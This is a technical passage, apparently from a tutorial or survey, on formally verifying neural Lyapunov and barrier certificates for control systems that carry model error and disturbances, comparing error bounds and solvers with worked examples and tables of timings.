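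If the engineer keeps only the number 0.034 and lets the cubic term differ from the chords by that much in either direction, the proved range shrinks to about 0.205 to 0.762. The enclosure gives a wider range because it also includes the facts that the error is zero at the breakpoints and always has the same sign. An engineer who has the full enclosure should give it to the solver instead of the convenient constant ε.

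OVERT computes which states a discrete-time system with a neural controller can reach in a limited time, but its enclosures work equally well in a certificate check. *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) continues this work with another algorithm for computing reachable states. Sidrane and colleagues also explain that a model fitted to data cannot replace these enclosures, because it may lie above the true function in one place and below it in another, by unknown amounts, so a proof about the model does not carry over to the original system.

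Some verifiers need no separate error bound ε when the equations are known. Vertovec and colleagues use linear bounds on the dynamics in their barrier check, and these bounds already include the approximation error. On the two benchmarks that dReal also finished, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. *Hyperlyve* applies its tests to the exact smooth equations within each region where the neural Lyapunov function is linear, so it does not need to approximate the dynamics.

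### Neural abstractions

A neural network can also replace the whole vector field. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, train a network N to imitate a known vector field f and then prove that

|f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the region.

They call the pair of N and ε a neural abstraction. It stands for the disturbed system

dx/dt = N(x) + d, with |d| ≤ ε.

Every trajectory of the original system that stays in the region is also a trajectory of the abstraction, because the true velocity at each moment differs from N(x) by a vector of size at most ε, and d can equal that vector. A safety proof for the abstraction therefore applies to the original system. The converse fails because the abstraction also has trajectories that the original lacks. If the original system already has a disturbance of size up to w̄, the network must approximate f to within ε − w̄, so that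 the approximation error and the disturbance add up to at most ε.

To prove the bound, they use the same train-and-check loop as for neural Lyapunov functions, with dReal searching for a state whose error exceeds ε. The first guess for ε can be the largest error at the training samples plus some slack. A poor guess does not make the result unsound, because dReal checks the bound over the whole region.

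Because the solver works with the formula for f, the method does not require f to have a Lipschitz constant. Abate and colleagues proved safety for two systems whose equations contain roots, which have infinite slope at zero. Flow\*, an established tool for computing reachable states, failed on both. But on a jet engine model with smooth equations, Flow\* took 1.3 seconds and the neural abstraction took 215 seconds. Certifying the error took the largest share of the time, and no network had more than 28 hidden units.

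A more accurate abstraction is not always more useful, because it can be harder to analyse. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares networks with piecewise constant, piecewise linear and smooth outputs. A piecewise constant model is the easiest to analyse, but it is coarse and cannot be trained by gradient descent because its slope is zero almost everywhere. Smooth networks can follow the original system more closely, but the safety check must then handle nonlinear equations.

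### Local Taylor models

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, speed up the certification step by avoiding nonlinear arithmetic in the solver. They divide the region into boxes and replace f in each box by its first-order Taylor expansion around the centre c:

f(x) = f(c) + J(c)·(x − c) + remainder,

where J(c) is the matrix of first derivatives at c. For each component of f, the remainder has size at most ½·H·|x − c|², where H bounds the norm of that component's second-derivative matrix in the box. The procedure for a box is:

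1. Compute an interval that contains the remainder. If the interval is wider than ε, split the box.
2. Otherwise, ask the network verifier Marabou whether N can differ by ε or more from the linear expression plus some remainder in the interval.
3. If this is impossible, certify the box.
4. If Marabou returns a state, evaluate the true f there. An error above ε is a real counterexample. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the box must be split.

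Splitting works because halving a box in every direction cuts the remainder to roughly a quarter. For the term x³ on the box from 0.5 to 0.9, the remainder lies between 0 and 0.092, so with ε = 0.05 even a network that reproduced x³ perfectly would fail. After one cut in the middle, the remainder is at most 0.019 on the left half and 0.025 on the right, and the same network passes on both.

The program mainly splits boxes in the directions that contribute most to the Taylor error, and it treats each component of the velocity separately. A component that is linear in the state has no remainder, so it may need no splitting. The boxes are independent, so several processors can work on them at once.

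The table compares certification times for this method and for dReal, with a limit of one hour. The small networks have one or two hidden layers and at most 26 hidden units in total, and the large ones have three layers of 64 units.

| System | Variables | Network | Local Taylor models | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | small | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| Water tank | 1 | large | 0.56 s | 459 s |
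| Jet engine | 2 | small | 4.35 s | 27.2 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | large | 19.3 s | over 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | small | 0.18 s | 39.4 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | large | 69.5 s | over 1 hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | large | 94.5 s | over 1 hour |

The spacecraft has five state variables and two control inputs. The larger networks also had to meet tighter bounds. ε fell from 0.039 to 0.012 for the jet engine and from 0.097 to 0.007 for the water tank.

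Mathiesen and colleagues measure the error by its largest component, so a Lyapunov check has to cover every disturbance in a box rather than in a Euclidean ball.

### Test error and certified error

A small average error on test data does not imply a small worst-case error. In another experiment, Mathiesen and colleagues checked a network that predicts the next 50 states of a two-variable system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. The verifier certified that the error stayed within the permitted 0.1 on 99.03 percent of the region. The violations it found came from two starting states near a corner, where training data are often sparse. An engineer can use such a partial result by keeping the system out of the uncertified boxes.

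A proved bound also covers only the two functions the program compared. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with five layers of 1,024 units on trajectories of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. They then trained a much smaller network to imitate the large one and proved that the two networks differ by at most 0.6. This does not bound the error of either network relative to the Lorenz system itself. The program examined 3.5 million boxes and took 89 hours to complete the proof.

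This 0.6 does not bound the small network's distance from the Lorenz system. If the large network had an error of up to 0.3, for example, the small one could be off by as much as 0.9. Comparing the large network with the Lorenz equations could give a bound on its error, but a real machine known only from measurements has no such equations to compare against.

### A bound from samples and Lipschitz constants

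Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, derive a bound for this second situation. They fit a network φ to measured velocities, then train a controller and a neural Lyapunov function on φ. They use the distance between the samples to extend the proof to the plant f.

Let z be any combination of state and control input, and let s be the nearest sample. The covering radius r is the greatest such distance, so |z − s| ≤ r. Going from f(z) to φ(z) by way of the sample gives three steps:

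|f(z) − φ(z)| ≤ |f(z) − f(s)| + |f(s) − φ(s)| + |φ(s) − φ(z)|.

If K_f is a Lipschitz constant of the plant, the first term is at most K_f·r. The second is at most α, the largest error at any sample. The third is at most K_φ·r, where K_φ is a Lipschitz constant of the network. The bound is therefore

ε = K_f·r + α + K_φ·r.

The margin method from the previous section then extends the proof to the plant. If the gradient of V has length at most L, V decreases along the plant's trajectories wherever V' < −L·ε for the model. Zhou and colleagues use a separate argument for the excluded neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where they assume that the linearised equations are known.

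They report parameters for a unicycle following a circular path and for an inverted pendulum. The rows for ε and L·ε below can be calculated from the other entries.

| Quantity | Unicycle | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| K_f | 45 | 33.214 |
| K_φ | 108 | 633.806 |
| r | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| α | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| ε | 0.0223 | 0.0384 |
| L | 4.43 | 0.51 |
| L·ε | 0.099 | 0.0196 |
| Decrease required in the query | 0.1 | 0.02 |

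In both cases, L·ε is just below the decrease the solver checked, so the arithmetic is right. The conclusion also depends on whether the inputs are correct.

### How many samples the covering radius needs

A sample can cover at most the disc of radius r around it. The pendulum's region is a disc of radius 4 in the plane of angle and angular velocity. Covering it takes at least

(4/0.00005)² = 6.4 billion samples.

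This figure is a calculation from the published parameters and does not appear in the paper. It is a lower limit because the small discs must overlap to leave no gaps, and because it counts only the states, while the pendulum network also takes the motor torque as an input. Covering all torques from −20 to 20 at the same radius would need at least 3.8 × 10¹⁵ samples. For the unicycle, the states alone require at least 64 million samples.

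Zhou and colleagues give only one sample count, 9 million, for the Van der Pol oscillator, which has no control input. For the unicycle and the pendulum, they mention a much larger, uniformly sampled test set but don't give its size. If 9 million samples were spread as evenly as possible over the pendulum's disc, the covering radius would be at least 0.0013. Then ε would be about 0.89, and V would have to decrease at a rate of 0.46 instead of 0.02. Random samples would leave larger gaps, and so give a larger radius.

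Without a data set that has the stated r, the formula does not establish the pendulum result. The Lyapunov function may still be valid. Zhou and colleagues knew the true equations of all three systems and found the functions valid when tested on those equations, but an engineer who does not know the plant's equations cannot run that test.

### Why the plant's Lipschitz constant is an assumption

A program can compute K_φ from the network's weights and α from the data. K_f depends on the unknown plant, but Zhou and colleagues assume it is known. For the unicycle, they computed it from the derivatives of the true equations. Their value for the pendulum also matches its true equation. The acceleration changes by up to 19.62 per radian of angle, by 2.67 per unit of angular velocity and by 26.67 per unit of torque, and the square root of the sum of the squares of these rates is 33.214.

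Finite data cannot supply an upper limit on K_f. The steepest slope between two samples is a lower limit, because the plant may change faster in between. Suppose someone measures the velocity in the scalar example at 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, and every value fits −x + x³. The plant

dx/dt = −x + x³ + 0.5·sin²(50πx)

fits the same data, because the extra term is zero at every sample. Halfway between samples it adds 0.5 to the velocity, which is enough to push the state outwards. A state that starts at 0.5 comes to rest before it reaches 0.49. The data suggest a Lipschitz constant below 1.5 on |x| ≤ 0.9, but the true one is nearly 80.

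Denser sampling would detect this plant's oscillation, but a faster oscillation would again fit the new data. The limit on K_f has to come from outside the data, for example from known masses and stiffnesses. Some plants, such as those with dry friction, have no limit because the friction force reverses abruptly when the direction of sliding changes, which makes the velocity field jump.

### Smoother models and noisy measurements

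In the pendulum example, the network's Lipschitz constant K_φ accounts for 95 percent of the sum K_f + K_φ. If K_φ were as small as the plant's constant K_f, the same error bound would allow a covering radius ten times as large. In two dimensions, the larger radius would require about a hundredth as many samples.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use networks whose construction limits their Lipschitz constant. They also refine the error bound by adding a constant c for errors in the measured velocities, which engineers usually have to estimate from successive positions. A second refinement combines each sample's error with the size of its neighbourhood, so the bound does not add the worst fit in one area to the sparsest sampling in another.

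The algorithm divides the state space into small cells. For each cell, it tries several nearby samples and keeps the lowest bound they give. It then reports the largest of these bounds over all cells. The algorithm treats the measured velocities as exact, so c must still be added to the result to get a strict bound on the distance to the plant.

The table compares ordinary networks with the paper's Lipschitz networks. The typical test error, taken as the square root of the reported mean squared error, is nearly the same for both.

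| System | Proved bound, ordinary | Proved bound, Lipschitz | Typical test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.36 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Two-link robot arm | 4.11 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

The two types of network do equally well on test error, but the proved bounds are smaller for the smoother networks, in two cases by a factor of almost five. These bounds are still 7 to 17 times the typical test error. Some of this gap is unavoidable because a maximum is larger than an average, and some comes from assuming that the plant and network diverge as fast as their Lipschitz constants allow.

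Wei and colleagues also bound how far a simulated trajectory can drift from the true one. If the velocity error is at most ε and the network has Lipschitz constant γ, the distance after time t is at most (ε/γ)·(e^(γt) − 1). For the Van der Pol oscillator, where ε = 0.90 and γ = 4.02, this bound is about 12 after one time unit. A certificate avoids this exponential growth because it uses the velocity error at each state separately instead of accumulating it along a trajectory.

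### Bounds that hold with a probability

Covering a region densely soon becomes impossible as the number of variables grows, so many methods give a bound that holds only with a stated probability. These methods differ in what they treat as random, which determines whether the bound can serve as ε in a robust condition.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses a kernel, which specifies how strongly the function's values at two states are related, and the data then determine a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x) at every state. The error bound is b·s(x), which is small near the samples and large far from them. It can be used as a state-dependent ε(x) in the robust condition if b is large enough for the bound to hold at all states simultaneously. The usual two standard deviations are not enough, because they apply to a single state.

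The probability attached to the band can have two meanings. In a Bayesian analysis, the plant is a random draw from the chosen distribution. In the other version, the plant is fixed and only the measurement noise is random. The user then assumes that a norm of the plant's vector field, which measures how rough the field is relative to the kernel, is at most B. B serves the same purpose as K_f, and finite data cannot confirm either of them.

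Kernel methods can also give a bound with no probability in it. If the measurements are exact and g is the interpolating function with the smallest norm, then for a scalar velocity f

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ P(x)·√(B² − ‖g‖²),

where P(x) depends only on the kernel and the positions of the samples. Similar bounds exist for noise of limited size. They hold at every state, like the covering bound, but they can take advantage of smoothness that a Lipschitz constant does not express.

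Conformal prediction bounds the model's error without assuming anything about the plant's smoothness. The engineer sets aside, say, 999 samples not used in training, computes the model's error at each, and takes the 990th smallest error as the bound. If a new state comes from the same distribution as these samples, the model's error there exceeds the bound with probability at most 1 percent.

That probability is taken jointly over the calibration samples and one new state, so it does not guarantee that the bound holds everywhere. The two slivers where the earlier candidate V = x² + 2400·y² failed to decrease covered about one part in 15,000 of the disc, so a method that can leave out 1 percent of the states could easily miss them. The states that the controlled plant visits also rarely follow the distribution of the calibration data. A conformal bound can therefore support a statement about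 typical states, but it cannot replace ε in a condition that must hold for all states.

The scenario approach applies sampling to the certificate conditions themselves. Wu and colleagues, for example, impose the barrier condition only for recorded disturbances. Their guarantee gives a probability of failure under future disturbances, with a confidence that refers to the recorded ones. Earlier scenario methods for stochastic systems need Lipschitz constants, but theirs does not because they know the dynamics.

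They need more samples when the barrier is more flexible, for instance when it has more free coefficients, because the search chooses the barrier after seeing the samples. A standard inequality for a barrier fixed in advance does not automatically apply to one chosen to fit the data. Wu and colleagues point out that several earlier papers apply such an inequality without the extra justification it needs.

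| Method | Main assumption | What the probability refers to | Covers every state in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering bound | Lipschitz constant of the plant | none | yes |
| Kernel bound | norm limit B, limited noise | none | yes |
| Gaussian process | chosen distribution, or norm limit B and a noise model | the noise, and in the Bayesian version also the plant | yes, with a band for all states at once |
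| Conformal prediction | calibration and new states from one distribution | the calibration samples and one new state | no |
| Scenario approach | known dynamics, independent disturbance samples | the recorded and the future disturbances | yes, but not every disturbance |

Zhou and colleagues prefer worst-case bounds for safety-critical systems because Gaussian-process guarantees hold only with high probability. The choice also depends on which assumption the engineer can justify, because a covering bound that uses a guessed K_f is no more reliable than the guess, even though the bound is not probabilistic.

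### The scalar example with a model error

Suppose the term x³ in the scalar example is only a model of an unknown function g(x), such as the force of a nonlinear spring. A bench test measures g at evenly spaced states between −0.9 and 0.9. The model's slope there is at most 2.43, and the spring's design limits the slope of g to 2.5. If the worst error at a sample is α = 0.01 and the covering radius is r = 0.008, then

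(2.5 + 2.43)·0.008 + 0.01 = 0.0494,

so ε = 0.05 is a valid bound. It takes only 113 samples. With the same constants and the same range for each variable, an evenly spaced grid would need about 25,600 samples for two state variables and about 4 × 10¹⁴ for six.

In the query, the model error is one more variable e, with |e| ≤ 0.05, added to the velocity next to w. The worst case is now

V' = |x|·(|x|³ − 0.8|x| + 0.15),

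which is negative for about 0.197 < |x| < 0.779. A query restricted to 0.20 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.77 therefore returns "unsat" with a solver precision of 10⁻⁶. The model error widens the residual set from |x| ≤ 0.13 to |x| ≤ 0.20 and lowers the outer limit from 0.82 to 0.77.

The margin method of Zhou and colleagues would give a weaker result here. On |x| ≤ 0.77 the gradient of V has size at most 0.77, so the required margin is 0.77·0.05 = 0.0385 at every state. With a and w still in the query, the check then proves decrease only for |x| above about 0.32. Keeping e as a variable adds one dimension to the query but reduces the residual set by more than a third.

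The measurements have to cover every state the proof uses. A trajectory that starts within |x| ≤ 0.77 never leaves that interval, so it stays where the bound of 0.05 applies. If the bench test had stopped at 0.6, the same query would still return "unsat", but the proof would apply to the plant only up to 0.6.

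## How robust conditions change the solver's work

The spring example showed that keeping an uncertain quantity as a variable gives a more accurate answer than using a margin. But the solver then has a larger space to search. Uncertainty also adds terms that loosen the bounds over each box and reduces the amount by which the condition holds. The scalar example is small enough to measure each effect separately.

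### More variables

Suppose a solver cuts each axis into 100 cells and checks every resulting box. Two state variables give 10⁴ boxes, and adding two uncertain quantities gives 10⁸. If V' is affine in both quantities, the solver can check just the four corners of their rectangle for each state box, which takes 4·10⁴ checks. The dual-norm formula replaces a vector of disturbances with one term, so the count stays at 10⁴.

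Branch-and-bound solvers cut boxes only where needed, so their work depends on the form of V' as well as the number of variables. In V' = −a·x² + x⁴ + x·w, a and w each occur once. For positive x, the crude upper bound on a box uses a = 0.8 and w = 0.1. If the solver cuts the interval for a or w, one half still contains that value, and the bound on that half is as high as before. Only cuts in x help. On 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.7, a solver that cuts only x finishes after examining 5 boxes. A solver that always cuts the longest side, choosing x in a tie, starts with a and examines 13 boxes.

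Splitting the interval of an uncertain quantity helps when the quantity enters nonlinearly or more than once. For example, the pendulum's length affects two coefficients, which interval arithmetic treats as independent. Splitting the length's interval recovers part of the dependence between them.

Sum-of-squares solvers write a polynomial of degree 6 as a quadratic form in all the monomials of degree up to 3, rather than dividing the domain into boxes. The matrix of this form must be positive semidefinite. Going from four variables to seven increases the matrix from 35 rows to 120 and the number of coefficients to match from 210 to 1,716. In a dense interior-point solver, the time for each step grows roughly with the cube of the number of coefficients, so a step takes about 550 times as long.

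If the three extra variables are parameters in a box and V' is affine in them, the engineer can check a given V by solving eight small problems, one for each corner, instead of the large one. If the variables are the components of a disturbance in a Euclidean ball, eliminating them is less attractive. Squaring to remove the norm raises the degree from 6 to 12, and the matrix for four variables then has 210 rows. Keeping the three components as variables would take less computation.

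### Bounds over a box

On 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.7, interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of −0.0099 for the nominal condition, which was enough to verify it. For the robust condition it gives

−0.8·0.25 + 0.2401 + 0.1·0.7 = +0.1101.

The true maximum is about −0.082, so the condition holds, but the solver has to split the box to prove it. Splitting at 0.6 and 0.65 gives three boxes with upper bounds of −0.0104, −0.0445 and −0.0279, all negative.

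The robust bound is higher than the nominal bound mostly because the true maximum rises from −0.1875 to −0.082, which leaves less room for error. The disturbance term also loosens the bound slightly, increasing its gap above the true maximum from 0.178 to 0.192.

The table gives the smallest number of boxes interval arithmetic needs to verify each condition for positive x. In the robust column, the solver splits boxes only along x.

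| Range of x | Nominal condition | Robust condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 to 0.82 | 4 | 17 |
| 0.20 to 0.75 | 3 | 7 |

Each row uses the same function V and the same range, so the differences within a row come only from the robust condition. On the wider range, the boxes at both ends are only about 0.002 wide because the robust condition almost fails there.

### Margin and solver precision

The robust query on 0.13 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.82 needs a fine solver precision δ, because the decrease there can be as small as 0.00023. With δ = 0.01, the solver may return a false alarm. On 0.2 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.75, the decrease is at least 0.0104, so δ = 0.01 is enough. But this narrower range widens the residual set from 0.13 to 0.20 and shrinks the verified region from 0.82 to 0.75.

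How the query excludes the neighbourhood of the origin matters, because the δ-weakening loosens every inequality in the formula but leaves the declared ranges of the variables unchanged. If the query uses the assertion x² ≥ 0.04, the weakened version is x² ≥ 0.03, which admits states down to |x| = 0.173. The decrease there is only 0.0058, so the solver can again return δ-sat. Splitting the check into two queries, with x declared in [0.2, 0.75] in one and [−0.75, −0.2] in the other, avoids this.

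### Conditions with built-in slack

The ordinary Lyapunov conditions have no slack at the equilibrium, so a solver may return δ-sat near it however small δ is. There is a version of the conditions that numerical solvers can confirm. Its certificates are called ε-Lyapunov functions, where ε is the radius of a ball around the equilibrium. Because ε already stands for the model error, the radius is R below. V has to satisfy three conditions, for some smaller radius R' and some constants α > β and γ > 0:

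- V(x) ≥ α for every state in the region at distance R or more from the equilibrium,
- V(x) ≤ β for every state within distance R',
- V'(x) ≤ −γ for every state in the region at distance R' or more.

A trajectory that starts within R' can then never reach R, because V would have to rise from at most β to at least α, and V decreases everywhere between the two distances. This property is weaker than the usual stability, since the trajectory may still leave the inner ball for a while. The difference has no practical importance if R is small enough.

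For the robust scalar example, take R' = 0.2, R = 0.25 and the region |x| ≤ 0.75. The constants α = 0.030, β = 0.0215 and γ = 0.009 satisfy every inequality with more than 0.001 to spare, so a solver with δ = 0.001 must confirm them. More generally, if V and the vector field are continuous and the region is closed and bounded, a certificate that meets the conditions also meets them with some slack, after a small change in the constants if necessary. Any δ below that slack is precise enough. The engineer can find the constants by estimating the range of V and V' on each part of the region, so they do not introduce mixed quantifiers into the query.

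Barrier certificates have a similar version, with a slack s > 0. Initial states must satisfy B ≤ −s, and B' ≤ −γ must hold wherever B = −s. Trajectories then stay in B ≤ −s, and the states with B between −s and 0 separate them from the unsafe set. In the scalar example with B = x² − 0.25 and s = 0.01, the solver checks the condition at |x| ≈ 0.49, where the worst-case B' is −0.171. If the solver relaxes the equation B = −s by 0.005, it checks a thin band of states around these points. B is negative and decreasing throughout the band.

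A more permissive version lets trajectories cross the level −s for a limited time. Every trajectory that starts in the set B ≤ −s must be strictly deeper inside that set after a fixed time T, and until then B must stay below some negative number. The same argument then applies from the new state. This can prove safety with a function whose level sets are not invariant, but the solver has to follow trajectories over T instead of checking single states. With disturbances, it has to follow them for every disturbance signal.

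These conditions become robust when they hold for every p in the uncertainty model. If a disturbance persists at the equilibrium, a neighbourhood of the equilibrium has to be excluded anyway, so the robust query can be easier to decide numerically even though it has more variables. For example, a solver can decide the robust query on 0.2 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.75, which has three variables, with δ = 0.01. The nominal query on 0 < |x| ≤ 0.75 has only one variable, but no δ is small enough to decide it.

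### Bounds that use derivatives

A solver can also avoid cuts by computing better bounds, as Wei and colleagues (2026) do for neural Lyapunov functions. They write each condition as Φ(x) ≥ 0 and compute three lower bounds for Φ on a box, each from the value of Φ at the box's centre. Let q be the distance from the centre to a corner.

- The zeroth-order bound subtracts K·q, where K is a Lipschitz constant of Φ.
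- The first-order bound subtracts the largest change that the gradient at the centre predicts, plus ½·H·q², where H limits the size of the second derivatives.
- The second-order bound also uses the second derivatives at the centre, and its remainder shrinks with the cube of the box size.

The box from 0.5 to 0.7 in the scalar example shows the gain. The constants K and H and the limit on the third derivative hold for all x from 0 to 0.82.

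| Method | Upper bound on the worst-case V' |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | +0.110 |
| Zeroth order | +0.001 |
| First order | −0.066 |
| Second order | −0.081 |
| True maximum | −0.082 |

With either of the last two methods the solver can verify the box without cutting it.

For a neural network, H is hard to find without searching the network's whole input space. Wei and colleagues use Lipschitz networks, for which they derive formulas that calculate limits on the derivatives from the weights. When the layers have a fixed type and scale, the limit on the second derivatives grows linearly with the number of layers, and the limit on the third derivatives grows quadratically. In a test on randomly initialised networks, the second-derivative limit grew much faster for ordinary networks than for Lipschitz networks.

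The algorithm uses the best available bounds on each box. If the lower bound is negative, it cuts the box along its longest side and discards any part that lies in the excluded set. It stops with a failure if an upper bound on the smallest value of Φ is negative. A graphics processor handles many boxes at once. In the decrease condition, the controller has kinks where its output reaches a limit, so the algorithm expands the dynamics and the gradient of V but bounds the change in the controller using its Lipschitz constant. The disturbance enters through the dual-norm term and adds no variables.

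A theorem limits the number of boxes in the worst case. Suppose the longest side of the starting box is at most twice the shortest, n is the number of variables and vol is the volume of the box. To determine the minimum of Φ to within δ, the algorithm needs a number of boxes proportional to at most

(√n·K/δ)ⁿ·vol with zeroth-order bounds,

(n·H/δ)^(n/2)·vol with first-order bounds.

The exponent is halved. For four variables, with K = H = vol = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the two expressions equal 1.6·10²⁵ and 1.6·10¹³. The better bounds increase the computation per box, but only by a factor of about n for the first order and n² for the second.

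The algorithm usually stops well before it reaches this accuracy, so neither number is a forecast. If Φ is at least m everywhere, the program verifies a box as soon as K·q (or H·q² for the first order) is below m, so replacing δ with m in both formulas gives a more useful estimate. With four variables, halving the margin m can then multiply the number of boxes by 16 for zeroth-order bounds and by 4 for first-order ones. In the first-order formula, an extra variable multiplies the number of boxes by a factor that grows like 1/√m, so extra variables increase it most when the margin is small.

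The algorithm also reports success when its upper and lower bounds on the minimum differ by at most δ, which the experiments set to 10⁻⁶. This proves only that Φ ≥ −δ, so the algorithm can accept a false certificate, whereas dReal's "unsat" has no such tolerance. The decrease condition includes a required decrease ω(x), so V still decreases wherever ω(x) is larger than δ. At the edge of the excluded ball, ω is 0.006 for the pendulum but only 5·10⁻⁷ for the cartpole and 2.4·10⁻⁷ for the robot arm. For those two systems, a run that ended by this rule would not rule out a very slow increase in V near the ball. A larger ω or a smaller δ would fix this.

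### Times on six systems

Wei and colleagues compared their program with dReal and α,β-CROWN. The table gives the times for the decrease condition when V has two layers. They trained each system with four random seeds and averaged the times.

| System | States | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Their method, CPU | Their method, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | about 989 s | 4.4 s | 0.8 s | 0.7 s |
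| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | 3.8 s | invalid numbers | 1.5 s | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | about 107 s | invalid numbers | 1.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | over 4 h | invalid numbers | 89 s | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | over 6 h | invalid numbers | 1.9 h | 506 s |
| Robot arm (SCARA) | 8 | over 12 h | internal error | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

dReal ran for more than an hour in two of the four pendulum trials and three of the four trials with the third-order system, so its times for these systems can describe only the runs that finished. The α,β-CROWN entries mostly record software failures, which say little about how fast its method could be. It had no such trouble with the simpler condition V > 0, where it took 2.6 seconds for the cartpole and 11 seconds for the arm. The new program took 0.35 and 9 seconds.

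The new program's advantage over dReal comes more from its derivative bounds than from the graphics processor. It verified the cartpole in 89 seconds on an ordinary processor, but with zeroth-order bounds alone it failed to finish in 4 hours even on the graphics processor. For the pendulum, the zeroth-order version was faster, taking 0.17 seconds against 0.71 with derivative bounds, because a problem with two variables has few enough boxes that the bound that is quicker to compute takes less time overall.

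dReal scales especially poorly with network depth. To check V > 0 for the pendulum, it took 0.06 seconds with two layers, 55 seconds with three, and more than an hour with four. The new program took about 0.3 seconds in all three cases.

Lowering the limit on the Lipschitz constant of V also appears to reduce the time. For the arm, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cut the time from 9.5 hours to 5.1. Wei and colleagues warn against treating this as a real gain when δ stays fixed. Scaling V down shrinks both its decrease and the error of the bounds, so a fixed tolerance becomes coarser relative to the quantity the solver checks.

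The table does not include results for the same system with and without a disturbance, so it does not isolate how much solving time robustness adds. The six systems differ in their dynamics, controllers and disturbances, and none has an uncertain parameter that would add a variable. For the quadrotor, checking the decrease condition took about 640 times as long as checking V > 0, but the decrease condition also involves the dynamics and the controller.

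In the published settings for the pendulum, the disturbance barely loosens the zeroth-order bounds. The formula for the Lipschitz constant of the decrease condition has separate terms for the disturbance. With a torque disturbance of at most 0.4 N·m, against accelerations of up to about 25 rad/s² from gravity and the motor, these terms add less than 2 percent. If the disturbance slows the check, it probably does so by reducing the margin. A direct test would be to run the check with and without the disturbance term, using the same trained V and region, and compare the number of boxes.

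Vertovec and colleagues did not model disturbances, but their barrier checks show how a small margin adds work. Their program divides the state space into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions). It needed the finest mesh where the barrier or its condition was close to zero, and a coarse mesh was enough elsewhere. The size of the network had less influence on the number of regions. A network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units needed 9,142 regions, while one with two layers of 64 units, for a different system, needed 25,446. However, each region took about 16 milliseconds to check for the larger network and about 1 millisecond for the smaller one.

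### Certificates made of linear pieces

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the borders between the network's linear pieces, so derivative bounds do not apply. A solver can use the pieces directly instead. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, consider a barrier h that is non-negative on the safe side. They prove that trajectories cannot leave this side if and only if, on every linear piece that the boundary h = 0 passes through,

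g·f(x) ≥ 0 for every boundary state x in the piece,

where g is the constant gradient of h on that piece. The theorem assumes that h is zero only on the boundary of the safe side. This excludes flat stretches at zero, so the weak inequality is sound here.

Their program finds one such piece of the boundary by repeatedly halving a line between a safe and an unsafe state. It then moves to neighbouring pieces across the faces that the boundary crosses until it has found them all, which requires the boundary to be connected. For linear dynamics, checking each piece is a linear program. For nonlinear dynamics, Z3 can check each piece if the equations are polynomial, and dReal can check it otherwise. An optimiser that finds a boundary state with g·f(x) < 0 disproves the certificate.

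The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables. With one hidden layer of 32 units, the program took 3.9 seconds for a system with two variables, 5.3 seconds for one with three and 88 seconds for a linear one with four. With six variables and only 20 units, it took about 5.5 hours. Widening the layer also increases the time sharply. In the four-variable system, going from 32 to 48 units raised it from 88 seconds to 2.8 hours.

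Ren and colleagues do not model disturbances, but the dual-norm formula can extend their condition to include them. For a disturbance of Euclidean size up to w̄ that adds directly to the velocity, the condition on each piece becomes g·f(x) ≥ w̄·‖g‖₂. Because g is constant on the piece, the right-hand side is a single number. The pieces do not change, and a linear program remains a linear program. The disturbance therefore adds almost no computation to checking this type of certificate, although the condition is harder to satisfy.

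### Choosing a solver

The engineer should eliminate uncertain quantities before choosing a solver, because the number of remaining variables determines which solvers are practical. The limits in the table are rough and come from the published tests, most of which involve no uncertain variables.

| Certificate and dynamics | Solver | Treatment of uncertain quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, few variables, V given | Z3 | keep a few as variables |
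| Polynomial, V still to be found | sum-of-squares | corners, or multipliers in x alone; avoid squaring a norm |
| Sines or exponentials, two or three variables, V with at most two layers | dReal | keep one or two as variables |
| Smooth network, up to about eight variables | branch-and-bound with linear or derivative bounds, on a GPU | corners or a dual-norm term |
| ReLU barrier, continuous time, up to about six variables | enumeration of linear pieces | a constant on each piece |
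| ReLU network, discrete time, piecewise linear dynamics | Marabou | keep the perturbed next state as variables |

Before training the network, the engineer can choose its type to suit the solver. A smooth network with limited derivatives suits branch-and-bound, and a narrow ReLU network keeps the number of linear pieces down. Extra layers are worth testing before the engineer commits to them, because they can add much solving time and little verified area. For the cartpole, going from two layers to four raised the solving time for the decrease condition from 13 to 78 seconds, while the verified share of the state box grew only from 5.36 to 5.43 percent.

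Smoothness also affects the choice of disturbance model. A solver that requires derivatives of the whole condition cannot use the dual-norm term, because that term has a kink. Keeping a single disturbance as a variable preserves smoothness but adds one dimension. This is often acceptable for two or three state variables, but the eight-state arm already took 9.5 hours without an extra variable.

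## Reading the answer and repairing a failed check

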